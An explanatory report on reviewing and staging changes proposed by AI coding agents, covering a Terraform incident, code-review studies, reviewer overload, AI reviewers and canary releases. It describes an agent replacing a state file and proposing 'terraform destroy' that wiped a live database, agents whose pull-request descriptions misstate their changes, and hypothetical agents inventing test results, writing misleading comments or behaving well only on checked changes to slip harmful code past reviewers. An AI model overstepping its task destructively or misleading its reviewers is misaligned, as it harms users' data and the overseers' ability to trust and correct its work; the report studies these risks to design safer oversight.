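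The deletion took about an hour to unfold on the evening of 26 February:

1. Grigorev wanted to move a new website to AWS and added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised keeping them separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. With no record of the existing infrastructure, Terraform began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled, but by then some of them existed.
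3. He asked the agent to identify these duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only them. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent then said that it could not complete the deletion as it had been doing. It proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to him, and he let it run.

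Grigorev believed the command would delete the duplicates from that evening, and it probably would have if it had used that evening's state file. Because it used the old one, it deleted the platform's database, private network, server cluster, load balancers (which share traffic between servers) and the machine he used for access. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automatic backups he could see were gone too, but AWS staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

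A diff would not have helped here, because `terraform destroy` can be run without editing the infrastructure files. The text of the command was also the same whichever state file was in place. More expertise might not have helped much either. Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him.

Grigorev probably would have stopped if he had seen a list of what the command was about to delete. He had caught the missing state file earlier that evening because the list of new resources looked wrong, and a list that included his live database should have been at least as alarming. Terraform normally prints such a list and waits for confirmation, but his timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

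Replacing the state file was arguably the decisive step. It changed one file on a laptop and nothing on the live service, so an operator approving commands one at a time might have approved it without close examination. An organisation that sorts changes by potential harm should put state files in a strict class, because they determine what later commands do.

This is one person's account of his own mistake. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He has moved the state file to shared storage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He admits someone could still turn that protection off from the command line, but doing so takes a deliberate extra step.

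### What code review does find

Outage accounts leave out the faults that reviewers caught, so studies of reviewers' comments give a better picture of review, though they mostly cover program code.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied review at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classifying 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen discussions. Finding defects was the main reason for review for 44% of each surveyed group. But only 78 of the comments, or 14%, were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer or tidier code.

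Most of the defect comments (65) were about logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five were about security and three were about error handling, which is where Google's new code went wrong in 2025. These figures don't show how many such faults the reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many the code contained.

Microsoft's reviewers said that understanding the change was their main difficulty. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which was mainly deeper and more detailed. One programmer said that judging a small change often meant reading much more code than the change itself. This supports choosing approvers who know the affected system, as the previous section suggested.

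An older study, *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009), classified defects instead of comments. It observed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and collected the results of 23 reviews by students. The reviewers found 388 defects at the company and 371 in the student code. About 75% of these defects made the software harder to understand or modify but did not affect its visible behavior. Such defects matter over the life of a product but rarely cause an outage.

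The reviewers found no defects involving timing, such as two tasks interfering with each other, and none involving supporting systems or their configuration. The lack of timing defects is easy to explain, because the code did not run several tasks at once. The researchers thought it very unlikely that anyone would detect a configuration defect by reading code. The outages above fit that judgement, but the researchers did not test it by planting configuration faults.

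*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* also reports that about 75% of the changes made in response to review concerned maintainability, based on more than 1,400 such changes in two open-source projects.

Review is still a useful check on code. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an earlier estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, and the company's reviewers occasionally found faults in code outside the change under review. Reviewers also sometimes stop deliberate harm. In a UK AI Security Institute test reported in August 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had offered.

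Newer research suggests that reviewers look for much the same things in an AI agent's code as in a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on 3,177 pull requests written by AI agents. Besides whether the code worked, reviewers often raised documentation, restructuring, style, testing and security.

Human reviewers may need more discussion to assess AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and finds that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the code was worse, that it was harder to understand, or that reviewers trusted it less.

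Often, though, the reviewer is itself an AI system. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects. By its counts, about 39% of them had a recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of those and people alone 10%, while both took part in the rest. (A maintainer may also read a change without leaving a comment, so the data can't show how many changes nobody looked at.)

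An AI reviewer can read many more files than a person has time for, so it might connect a permission with a query elsewhere in the code. But if it receives only the diff, it lacks the same information about the live system. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, more than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments concerned code defects or improvements. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change and discussed how to test it, which is more likely to lead to something outside the diff.

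### Evidence to send with the diff

A reviewer can't be expected to remember every limit and dependency in a large service. Release tools can collect much of this information and show it beside the diff. They should do so without relying on the agent that proposed the change.

There are already signs that agents' descriptions of their changes can mislead. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that some descriptions understate a change or claim alterations that the agent never made, though only 1.7% of the pull requests were highly inconsistent in this way. Still, descriptions seem to influence reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research linking them to how reviewers engaged with a pull request and whether it was merged. An agent that wanted a harmful change approved could also invent a reassuring test result, unless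 a separate system ran the test.

#### The infrastructure plan

For infrastructure, the most useful addition is the tool's list of resources to create, alter and delete. Deletions should come first, with the name of the live service each resource belongs to. A reviewer should also look for replacements, where the tool deletes a resource and creates a new one because it can't alter the original in place. A small edit to a database's description can cause a replacement, and the new database may be empty.

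The plan has several blind spots:

- It depends on the state file. With the wrong one, it accurately describes an operation that nobody intended.
- It generally omits resources that the tool doesn't manage, such as a server that an engineer added by hand.
- It lists a database as one item, whether the database is empty or holds years of customer records.
- It can go out of date between approval and execution. Terraform can save a plan and later apply that exact plan, which is safer than calculating a new one after the reviewer has gone.

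A plan would have helped little in Google's outage, because the policy record didn't create or delete any servers. For changes like that, the reviewer needs to know what the program does with the new values.

#### Tests with the new configuration

Software tests usually run a program with default settings or values the test's author chose, so a program can pass all its tests and still fail with the live service's settings. Sun and colleagues built "ctests" to catch such failures. A ctest runs the real program code with the live configuration plus the proposed change, and checks that the program still behaves correctly.

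They made these tests by adapting the existing tests of five open-source systems, replacing fixed settings with values that could vary. They left out any setting for which a test worked only with one particular value. This produced 7,974 ctests. When someone changes a setting, only the tests that use it need to run.

In the database HBase, for example, a change raised a setting from 0.1 to 2, although the value should have been between 0 and 1. HBase didn't enforce this range, and a reviewer who didn't know it would have seen one plausible number replace another. A ctest run with the value 2 showed that HBase calculated the wrong number of workers to handle requests.

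The researchers tried the method on 64 real configuration failures from the systems' public bug records. They used only tests from the version in which each failure occurred, to avoid relying on tests written afterwards. The automatically adapted tests caught 51 of the failures, or 80%. With small manual edits, they caught 62, or 97%. The 80% figure is probably the safer guide for a company that has not yet had the failure and doesn't know which tests to edit.

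In 13 of the 64 cases, the new setting was valid and the bug was in the program. Once edited, the tests caught 11 of these. The other two failures were in code that no existing test ran. Tools that check only whether a value is allowed could not have caught any of the 13, and a person reading the value would have had similar difficulty.

The tests did worse on 1,055 errors that the researchers introduced deliberately. Used this time without manual edits, they missed 300 of the errors, or 28%. In most of those cases, the tests never triggered the error's effect or could not detect it. Many of the missed effects were on performance.

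A ctest-style check might have prevented Google's outage. If a test had run the new quota code with the proposed policy record, Service Control would have crashed on a test machine instead of in every region. But this assumes that a test for that code existed. Release tools should therefore also report whether any test or live request has run the code that a change will trigger, and give a warning when all tests pass but none of them ran that code.

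Testing takes a modest amount of time for most changes. A full run for one configuration file took less than ten minutes on average in three of the five systems, once the researchers left out the slowest tests, and roughly 40 to 50 minutes in the other two. This can still be too slow for companies that change configuration constantly. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes a tool at Meta that handles several sets of changes per second at peak and serves more than 99% of the company's thousands of services. Meta's engineers treat safe configuration changes as a main part of preventing outages, because a change can expose a bug within seconds.

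#### Replayed traffic

Some valid settings cause trouble only under load. In *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration*, Hu, Huang and Huang (2020) call a setting "specious" if it is valid but makes a live service unexpectedly slow, and they warn that even careful administrators can be misled. An ordinary test sends a few requests and checks the answers, so it may not reveal the slowdown.

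To look for these faults, engineers can record requests to the live service and replay them against a test copy that has the proposed change. They then compare errors, response times and memory use with a copy that doesn't have it. The recording should include a busy period, such as a Saturday sale, because engineers can learn little from light traffic about how the change will behave under heavy load.

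Replay also has limits. The test copy must not charge or email customers, so engineers have to disconnect some of the parts that might fail. Recorded requests can contain personal data. And last week's traffic won't trigger code for a feature that customers haven't used yet, so replay alone would probably have missed the fault in Google's quota checks.

#### A list of dependents

The reviewer also needs to know which programs read the data or use the resource that the change affects. Engineers can list these programs by hand, but the list will go out of date. A list drawn from records of connections and queries is more reliable. For Cloudflare's permission change, the list would have had to include the query that built the bot-detection file and the software that received the file, because the failure occurred two steps away from the database.

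If the list follows every connection, it may soon include most of the company's systems. It's more useful to rank the dependents by how many users they serve and show any hard limits, such as the 200-feature limit in Cloudflare's traffic software. A program that runs once a month may not appear in last week's records, so a short list doesn't prove that a change is safe.

Few changes need all of this evidence. An infrastructure plan may be enough for a new test server, while changes in the strictest classes justify waiting for the full set.

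### One small change, reviewed twice

Suppose customers of the online shop in the previous section complain that checkout is slow on Saturday evenings. An AI agent finds that the checkout program is waiting for database connections. Each checkout server may open at most 20, and the agent proposes raising the limit to 40.

The diff replaces one number with another. The agent's description is accurate, the new value is within the permitted range and the automated tests pass. A hurried reviewer approves it within a minute.

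A careful reviewer might look up how many connections the database can accept and find a limit of 500. The infrastructure files list eight checkout servers, and two other programs, for stock and invoices, use 150 connections between them. The new total would be (8 × 40) + 150 = 470, which is under the limit, so this reviewer approves the change too.

Now suppose that the release tools attach the following evidence:

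| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure plan | Alters one setting on eight servers; creates and deletes nothing |
| Test with the new value | The checkout program starts and opens 40 connections |
| Replay of last Saturday's traffic | Checkouts are faster; the database reaches 470 connections |
| Dependents, from live connections | Twelve checkout servers, plus the stock and invoice programs |

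The first three results look reassuring, but the plan lists eight servers and the live connections come from twelve. An engineer added the other four by hand during a sale and never recorded them. The replay missed them too, because the tools had built the test copy from the same files. These four servers take their settings from the shared configuration, so they would also receive the new value.

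With twelve servers, the total at a busy time would be (12 × 40) + 150 = 630. The database would start refusing connections at 500, and the stock and invoice programs could fail along with the checkout. Before the change, the total was only 390, so nobody had any reason to notice the extra servers. Trying the new value on one server would not have revealed the problem, because the total would have risen only to 410.

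The reviewer sends the change back and suggests 25 connections per server. That brings the total to 450 and leaves room for two more servers. They also ask the engineers to add the four missing servers to the infrastructure files before anyone relies on those files again.

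## Reviewing when AI multiplies the number of changes

The reviewer who sent back the connection limit had to study four kinds of evidence about one changed number. A team can do that for one change, but perhaps not for the twenty others its AI agents proposed in the same week.

Companies' own figures suggest that AI now writes a large share of new code. Anthropic estimated that AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code, though outsiders can't check how the company counted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a DORA report that put adoption of AI coding tools at 90% in 2025, and a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI every day.

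These figures don't show how much extra work reviewers get, which depends more on the number of changes. If AI wrote 90% of the code but a team released as many changes as before, its reviewers would have the same number to read. At one company, He and colleagues tracked the number of changes for more than two years.

### A company that set out to double its output

The company, which the researchers don't name, sells customer-support software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month within a year. The company paid for the AI tools and set no limits on their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

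Because developers started using AI in different months, the researchers could estimate its effect by comparing each developer's output before and after they first used it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. This method, called "staggered difference-in-differences", removes the effect of anything that affected everybody at once, such as a company-wide target, but not the effect of a new habit that a developer happened to adopt in the same month as AI.

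He et al. found that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that output in April 2026 was 1.46 times the earlier level. The simple average rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, but that increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median size grew from 35 to 61 lines.

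Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever caused it. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

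It helps to turn these percentages into counts. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end:

| Human review | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | About 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | About 146 |
| None | 11 | About 99 |
| Total | 100 | About 310 |

So reviewers were still commenting, and on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each commented on slightly more pull requests. The researchers' own count is similar. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to do a nearly fixed amount of careful review. The additional changes got either an approval without comment or no human review at all.

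(A silent approval can follow a careful reading. But it would be odd if the additional changes were all so good that nobody had anything to say about them.)

Pull requests that did get a commented review also took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from the first saved edit to the merge. That figure peaked at nearly 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. According to the researchers, the company kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster.

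### Whether quality suffered

If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, engineers should have had to undo or repair more of them. He and colleagues found little sign of this:

- The share of pull requests that engineers merged went from 91% to 85%. The researchers call this essentially flat, although it means that the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.
- The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly.
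- In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature. Authors seem to have been busier in general, without spending more of their effort on repairs.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the researchers say they can't rule out quality costs. The company decides which pull requests to label as AI-written, and it may have used AI for safer changes. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become lenient or automatic. These measures also exclude outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

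The share of changes that fail can also drop while the number of failures rises. Pull requests that undo earlier work grew to about 1.4 times their previous number per developer, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times, so their share fell. The number of failures matters more to a service's users than the share. A team that halves its failure rate but releases three times as many changes still has 50% more failures.

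The data also come from one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI. The review figures are simple trends over time, without the before-and-after comparison that He and colleagues used for output.

### Half the time for each change

Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of ten changes a week, or 200 minutes in total. If the load doubles to 20 changes, the reviewer can either spend 400 minutes a week on review or stay at 200 and give each change ten minutes.

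The ten minutes may also have to cover more code. If the typical change grows from 35 lines to 61, as it did at the company above, the time per line falls from about 34 seconds to about ten. Halving the review time doesn't necessarily halve the number of faults found, since some mistakes are obvious at a glance. Reviewers are most likely to skip the slow checks that go beyond the diff, such as comparing the servers listed in the files with those actually connected.

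Some reviewers may be spending more time on each change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) quotes data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams with high AI adoption. The data probably come from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Such data are also easy to misread, because software can record how long a pull request stayed open much more easily than how long anyone spent reading it.

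Per-command prompts divide an operator's attention even further. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator who approves everything without reading will go about ten working days, on average, before approving a dangerous request. During that time, a careful operator with the same agent would have an almost identical approval rate. A very high rate therefore can't show whether the agent is behaving well or the operator has stopped reading. It does suggest that most of the prompts are unnecessary. The agent's role could allow harmless commands in advance so that the remaining prompts stand out.

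### Conflicting evidence from open-source projects

Studies of public projects cover many more teams, but their results are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same projects over the same period. Among merged pull requests that people submitted with an AI agent's help, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those submitted without an agent.

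Fewer than 2% of merged pull requests submitted by automated accounts went without human attention. So maintainers do look at AI-written code, at least when it arrives under a bot's name. A person's name on the pull request might reassure them. People may also use agents mostly for easy tasks, as Gao and colleagues suggest but didn't test, and many of them may be able to merge their own work.

Reviewers may also become less thorough as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in 2025. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, overall approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests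 in the same projects declined over those months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing, justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument seems weaker than they suggest, because the agents received updates during 2025 and better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

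*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the most sharply conflicting findings. In its sample of public projects, the share of merged AI-written pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same share as for human-written ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common over the same months.

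Both trends could be real. Open-source maintainers often deal with strangers, and nobody has ordered them to double their output. The findings on habituation don't contradict either trend, since more pull requests could get a review while each review became less thorough.

Some of the disagreement also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who requested the work was the only person to examine 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, while the author was the only person to examine 21.5% of human-written ones. If the requesting developer counts as an independent reviewer, AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones. If not, they get less. A team that tracks its own review rate should count approvals by the requesting developer separately.

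The same paper mainly presents a theory of how AI affects review, based on what practitioners say. The researchers collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and forum threads and used AI models to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100. One practitioner wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests in a sprint (a work period, often two weeks) is "skimming, not reading". At 20 minutes each, those reviews would take six hours and 40 minutes of every working day over two weeks.

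Practitioners also say that AI-written code looks so tidy that reviewers check it less carefully. Some describe a loop in which shallow reviews teach reviewers less about the system, leaving them less able to review the next change. These are opinions, some from companies with a product to sell, and the researchers present the theory as something to test. The company data fit the claim about load quite well but can't show whether the loop exists. A later section covers ways to check whether anyone still understands the code.

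### Ways to ration attention

A team with more changes than it can review has to decide what to give up. If it makes no decision, hurried reviewers will make it for them, one silent approval at a time. The table applies five options separately to the reviewer above, who has 200 minutes and 20 proposed changes:

| Option | In the example | Time per reviewed change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit intake | Agents may submit ten changes a week | 20 minutes | Ten changes wait |
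| Keep changes small | Each change does one thing | 10 minutes, with less to read | More changes to track |
| Exempt low-risk classes | Eight changes need no person | About 17 minutes | No human check on those eight |
| Review a random sample | A person reads ten of the 20 | 20 minutes | Half the faulty changes go unread |
| Add an AI reviewer | It reads all 20 first | 10 minutes, partly spent on its comments | Misplaced trust in what it passes |

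Limiting intake is the only option that guarantees the old standard of review for every change. The tools could refuse new pull requests from an agent that already has ten waiting, except for urgent security patches, which have their own section below. Agents would produce less code than they could, but code that nobody has had time to check isn't finished work. A company that has just set a target for merged pull requests will find this option hard to accept.

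Under such a limit, agents or their operators may put more into each pull request, so pull requests also need a maximum size, because large mixed changes are harder to review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research in which reviewers were more likely to miss important changes when a pull request combined unrelated tasks. Small changes aren't necessarily safe either, as the connection limit showed. If an agent splits its work into five parts, the reviewer of the fifth should be able to see all five together.

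Exempting classes of changes from human review is safest when the classes are based on how far a change reaches and how easily it can be reversed, as described earlier. Practitioners in the opinion study argue that deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review shortens waiting times, and He and colleagues advise companies to do so. But such a policy offers only temporary relief. If AI output doubles again and the mix of changes stays the same, the reviewer in the example will have 24 changes that need human review and about eight minutes for each.

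Sampling works best for the exempt classes. If people check a random 10% of exempt changes, they have only a 10% chance of checking any particular faulty one, so sampling is a poor way to stop a particular disaster. But if an agent makes the same mistake in 30 changes, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The team can also use the sample to estimate how often exempt changes are faulty, which would be a better guide than the merge rate. The tools should choose the sample after the agent has submitted its work, so that the agent can't behave well only on the changes people will check.

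These options work better together. The reviewer in the example could exempt eight changes, check one of those at random and review the other 12. That leaves 13 reviews, with about 15 minutes for each. An intake limit would then keep the time per review from shrinking further.

### How much AI reviewers catch

The company in He and colleagues' study relied mainly on AI reviewers, which don't get tired and can start within seconds. Their measured detection rates vary widely.

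Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, report some of the best results. They collected 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, and asked AI models to review them without telling the models there was a bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. Each Claude Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost around $3.

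The results were up to 25.5% lower on 800 pull requests from two large company repositories, partly because a reviewer could see only 22.8% of the company bugs in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaved when it ran. The AI reviewers could have looked beyond the diff by running the code, but did so in only about 8% of their steps.

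*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates in a similar test. The strongest AI reviewers found about a third of the known defects, and Google's commercial product Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The two studies used different bugs, models and scoring rules, so a team can't use either result to predict how well its own reviewer will perform.

A reviewer that controls what goes live must also decide whether to accept each change. Shen and colleagues asked three Claude 5.5 models to accept or reject 90 AI-written patches for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' stricter standard. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. Opus 5.5 at high effort did best but still accepted 45% of the wrong patches.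 Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted about 59% of the wrong patches and rejected about 9% of the correct ones.

The standard may have been too strict, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Without those patches, the study no longer shows that higher effort catches more errors. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose tool uses an AI reviewer in this way, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad.

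The researchers count about 17 of every 100 Django patches that pass the usual tests as wrong. An automated reviewer that accepts 45% of those wrong patches would still let seven or eight through, so it is a useful filter but a weak replacement for human approval of a change with wide reach. Yang and colleagues similarly support review without people only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

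AI reviewers also give people more to read. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request in the open-source test. On 20 changes a week, that is about 120 comments, and reading them at a minute each would take 120 of the reviewer's 200 minutes. That time may not be well spent, since Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. A team could ask the AI reviewer for only its two or three most serious comments, because the best models rank their findings fairly well.

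### Whether the writer and the reviewer miss the same faults

When one AI system writes a change and another reviews it, the review adds little if both systems tend to miss the same mistakes. Some evidence suggests that a model can spot its own mistakes when asked to look for them. In a test described in *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code with proven security weaknesses and recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. This is encouraging, but all the code was vulnerable, so a model that labelled any code it saw as vulnerable would have scored 100%.

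Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than expected, because different models can make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites earlier research on models that answered mostly multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, they would match by chance about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors.

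Two reviews by the same model can also differ considerably. In the paper's measurements, pairs of reviews by one model had only 52.2% of their findings in common, so some of what a team gains from a second model might come simply from running a second review.

Yang and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the open-source bugs that human reviewers had originally caught. Combining three reviews by that model raised this to 68.0%, while combining reviews by three different models gave 66.8%. Of the bugs that people had found only after merging, a single review found 49.0%, three reviews by the same model found 53.6%, and reviews by three different models found 52.8%. Either combination cost more than three times as much as a single review. No model reviewed its own code in these tests, so they answer only part of the question.

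Human reviewers seem to complement an AI reviewer better than a second model does, but people and models still miss some of the same bugs. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so the bugs that people missed were also harder for the model. The researchers estimate that people and the model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That estimate assumes that people catch half of the bugs on their own, because the researchers took equal shares from the two groups. The total would be lower for a team whose reviewers catch less than half.

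The writer of a change can also mislead its reviewer. In one case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model Yang and colleagues tested approved it. That mistake was honest, but an agent that wanted a harmful change approved could write such comments on purpose. If the reviewer was a copy of the same model, the agent would have a good idea of what the reviewer would believe. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge detected deliberately harmful security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%. For changes with wide reach, it would be sensible to have one AI reviewer read the code without the agent's description or comments.

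A team can test its own combination of writer and reviewer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses a simple design that keeps the programming task the same and changes only which model writes the solution and which one reviews it. The team could run the same test on changes that have caused trouble in its own service. The test should include configuration and policy data as well as program code, because Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for configuration-heavy work, and configuration and policy changes caused several of the worst outages described above.

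## Releasing an approved change in stages

Both people and AI reviewers approve some faulty changes. Staged release gives a fault time to show while it still affects few users.

A typical staged release runs as follows:

1. The tools send the change to a trial group while every other machine keeps the old version.
2. They wait for an observation period and collect health measurements, such as crashes, error rates and response times.
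3. If the measurements stay normal, they widen the release to a larger group and wait again.
4. If the measurements get worse, they halt the release and usually restore the previous version, without asking anyone.

The tools should compare the trial group with machines running the old version at the same time. A busy Saturday raises error counts everywhere, so comparing Saturday's trial group with Friday's figures would make a sound change look faulty.

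### Who decides whether a release continues

Clare Liguori, a principal engineer at AWS, described Amazon's automated deployment process in *Automating Safe, Hands-off Deployments*, which AWS announced in *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020). In this process, code review is the last time an engineer examines and approves a change before it goes live, and later decisions are automated.

The tools release a change to a quiet region first and later to several regions at once. Within each region, they start with a single machine or a similarly small share of the traffic, then update the rest in batches, typically no more than a third at a time. A typical release waits at least one hour after each single-machine trial, 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. AWS's *Implement change* adds a rule against changing more than one availability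 zone (a separate group of data centres within a region) at the same time.

When an alarm fires, Amazon's deployment tools restore the previous version. Liguori said in a 2021 interview, quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, that the rollback has usually started before the on-call engineer has logged in.

Amazon makes over 150 million deployments a year, according to AWS's *Amazon Builders' Library FAQs*. That is nearly five a second, too many for people to watch each one, but people still choose the measurements and alarm thresholds. However, a published method doesn't prove that every team follows it. Amazon said its systems had let one engineer's error spread too far in the retail incidents of March 2026.

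Microsoft has automated the harder judgement of whether a particular release caused a particular fault. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which monitors releases across Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure previously relied on emails, approval by several parties and the experience of release managers. By the time of the paper, Azure had more than 300 releases a day, and about 45% of its clusters received more than one in a day. If machines in such a cluster start crashing, any or none of those releases could be responsible. In one case, software containers failed on more than 200 clusters around the time of an operating-system update, but the cause was faulty firmware.

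Azure's releases go through a test environment, a canary group and a pilot group, and then from lightly used regions to busier ones. Gandalf, the system that monitors these releases, collects fault signals from across Azure and checks which releases match them in time and place. It then estimates whether the harm is serious enough to stop the release. A fast analysis covers the hour before and the hour after each deployment, because most catastrophic faults appear within an hour of deployment. A slower analysis covers 30 days, because some faults take longer to appear; one described by Li et al. appeared more than 32 hours after deployment.

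Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that hosts customers' virtual machines, all at an early stage. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 92.4%, which implies roughly 13 false alarms. Its recall (the share of bad releases it caught) was 100%, but Li and colleagues define this to mean that no bad release caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults could still have got through.

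For the services that manage Azure's infrastructure, the reported precision is 94.9% and the reported recall is 99.8%, with two false alarms and two missed faults in over 1,200 regional deployments. The recall figure looks too high. At that precision, two false alarms imply about 37 correct ones, so with two misses, recall as usually calculated is 37 ÷ 39, or about 95%. The published 99.8% seems to be the share of all deployments, including healthy ones, that had no missed fault.

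These results are good, even though Microsoft was assessing its own system. They compare well with the earlier figures for AI reviewers because a live fault produces evidence that a diff doesn't contain. Release managers were sceptical of Gandalf at first but later enforced its decisions. In slides about its own service, Netflix (2015) argued for automating such decisions because people make "squishy" judgements, such as "That metric looks wonky", which are difficult to repeat or evaluate.

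### The size of the trial group and the length of the wait

Suppose a faulty change makes 1% of machines fail per hour, independently of one another. A trial group of *n* machines shows at least one failure within *t* hours with probability

1 − 0.99^(*n* × *t*)

If a faulty change has a 1% chance of causing a failure on each machine each hour, the chance of seeing at least one failure on 100 machines in one hour is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Watching 300 machines for one hour or 100 machines for three hours raises that chance to about 95%, because it depends only on the number of machine-hours. The expected number of failures is three in either case. An operator can therefore choose between exposing more users and delaying the release.

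Rarer faults take proportionally more machine-hours to detect. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an operator needs about three divided by each machine's hourly failure rate, or 3,000 machine-hours at a rate of 0.1%.

The next table covers a release to a service with 10,000 machines. The tools release the change to 10 machines, expand to 100 and then 1,000, and wait an hour at each size before expanding further. After the third wait, they release it to all the machines. Each cell gives the chance that at least one machine has failed by the end of the hour at that stage.

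| Machines failing per hour | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |

Ten machines are enough to reveal a fault that crashes half of them, and a larger first group would only harm more users. Detecting milder faults takes larger groups, so it makes sense to widen a release gradually instead of going from a single trial group to every machine.

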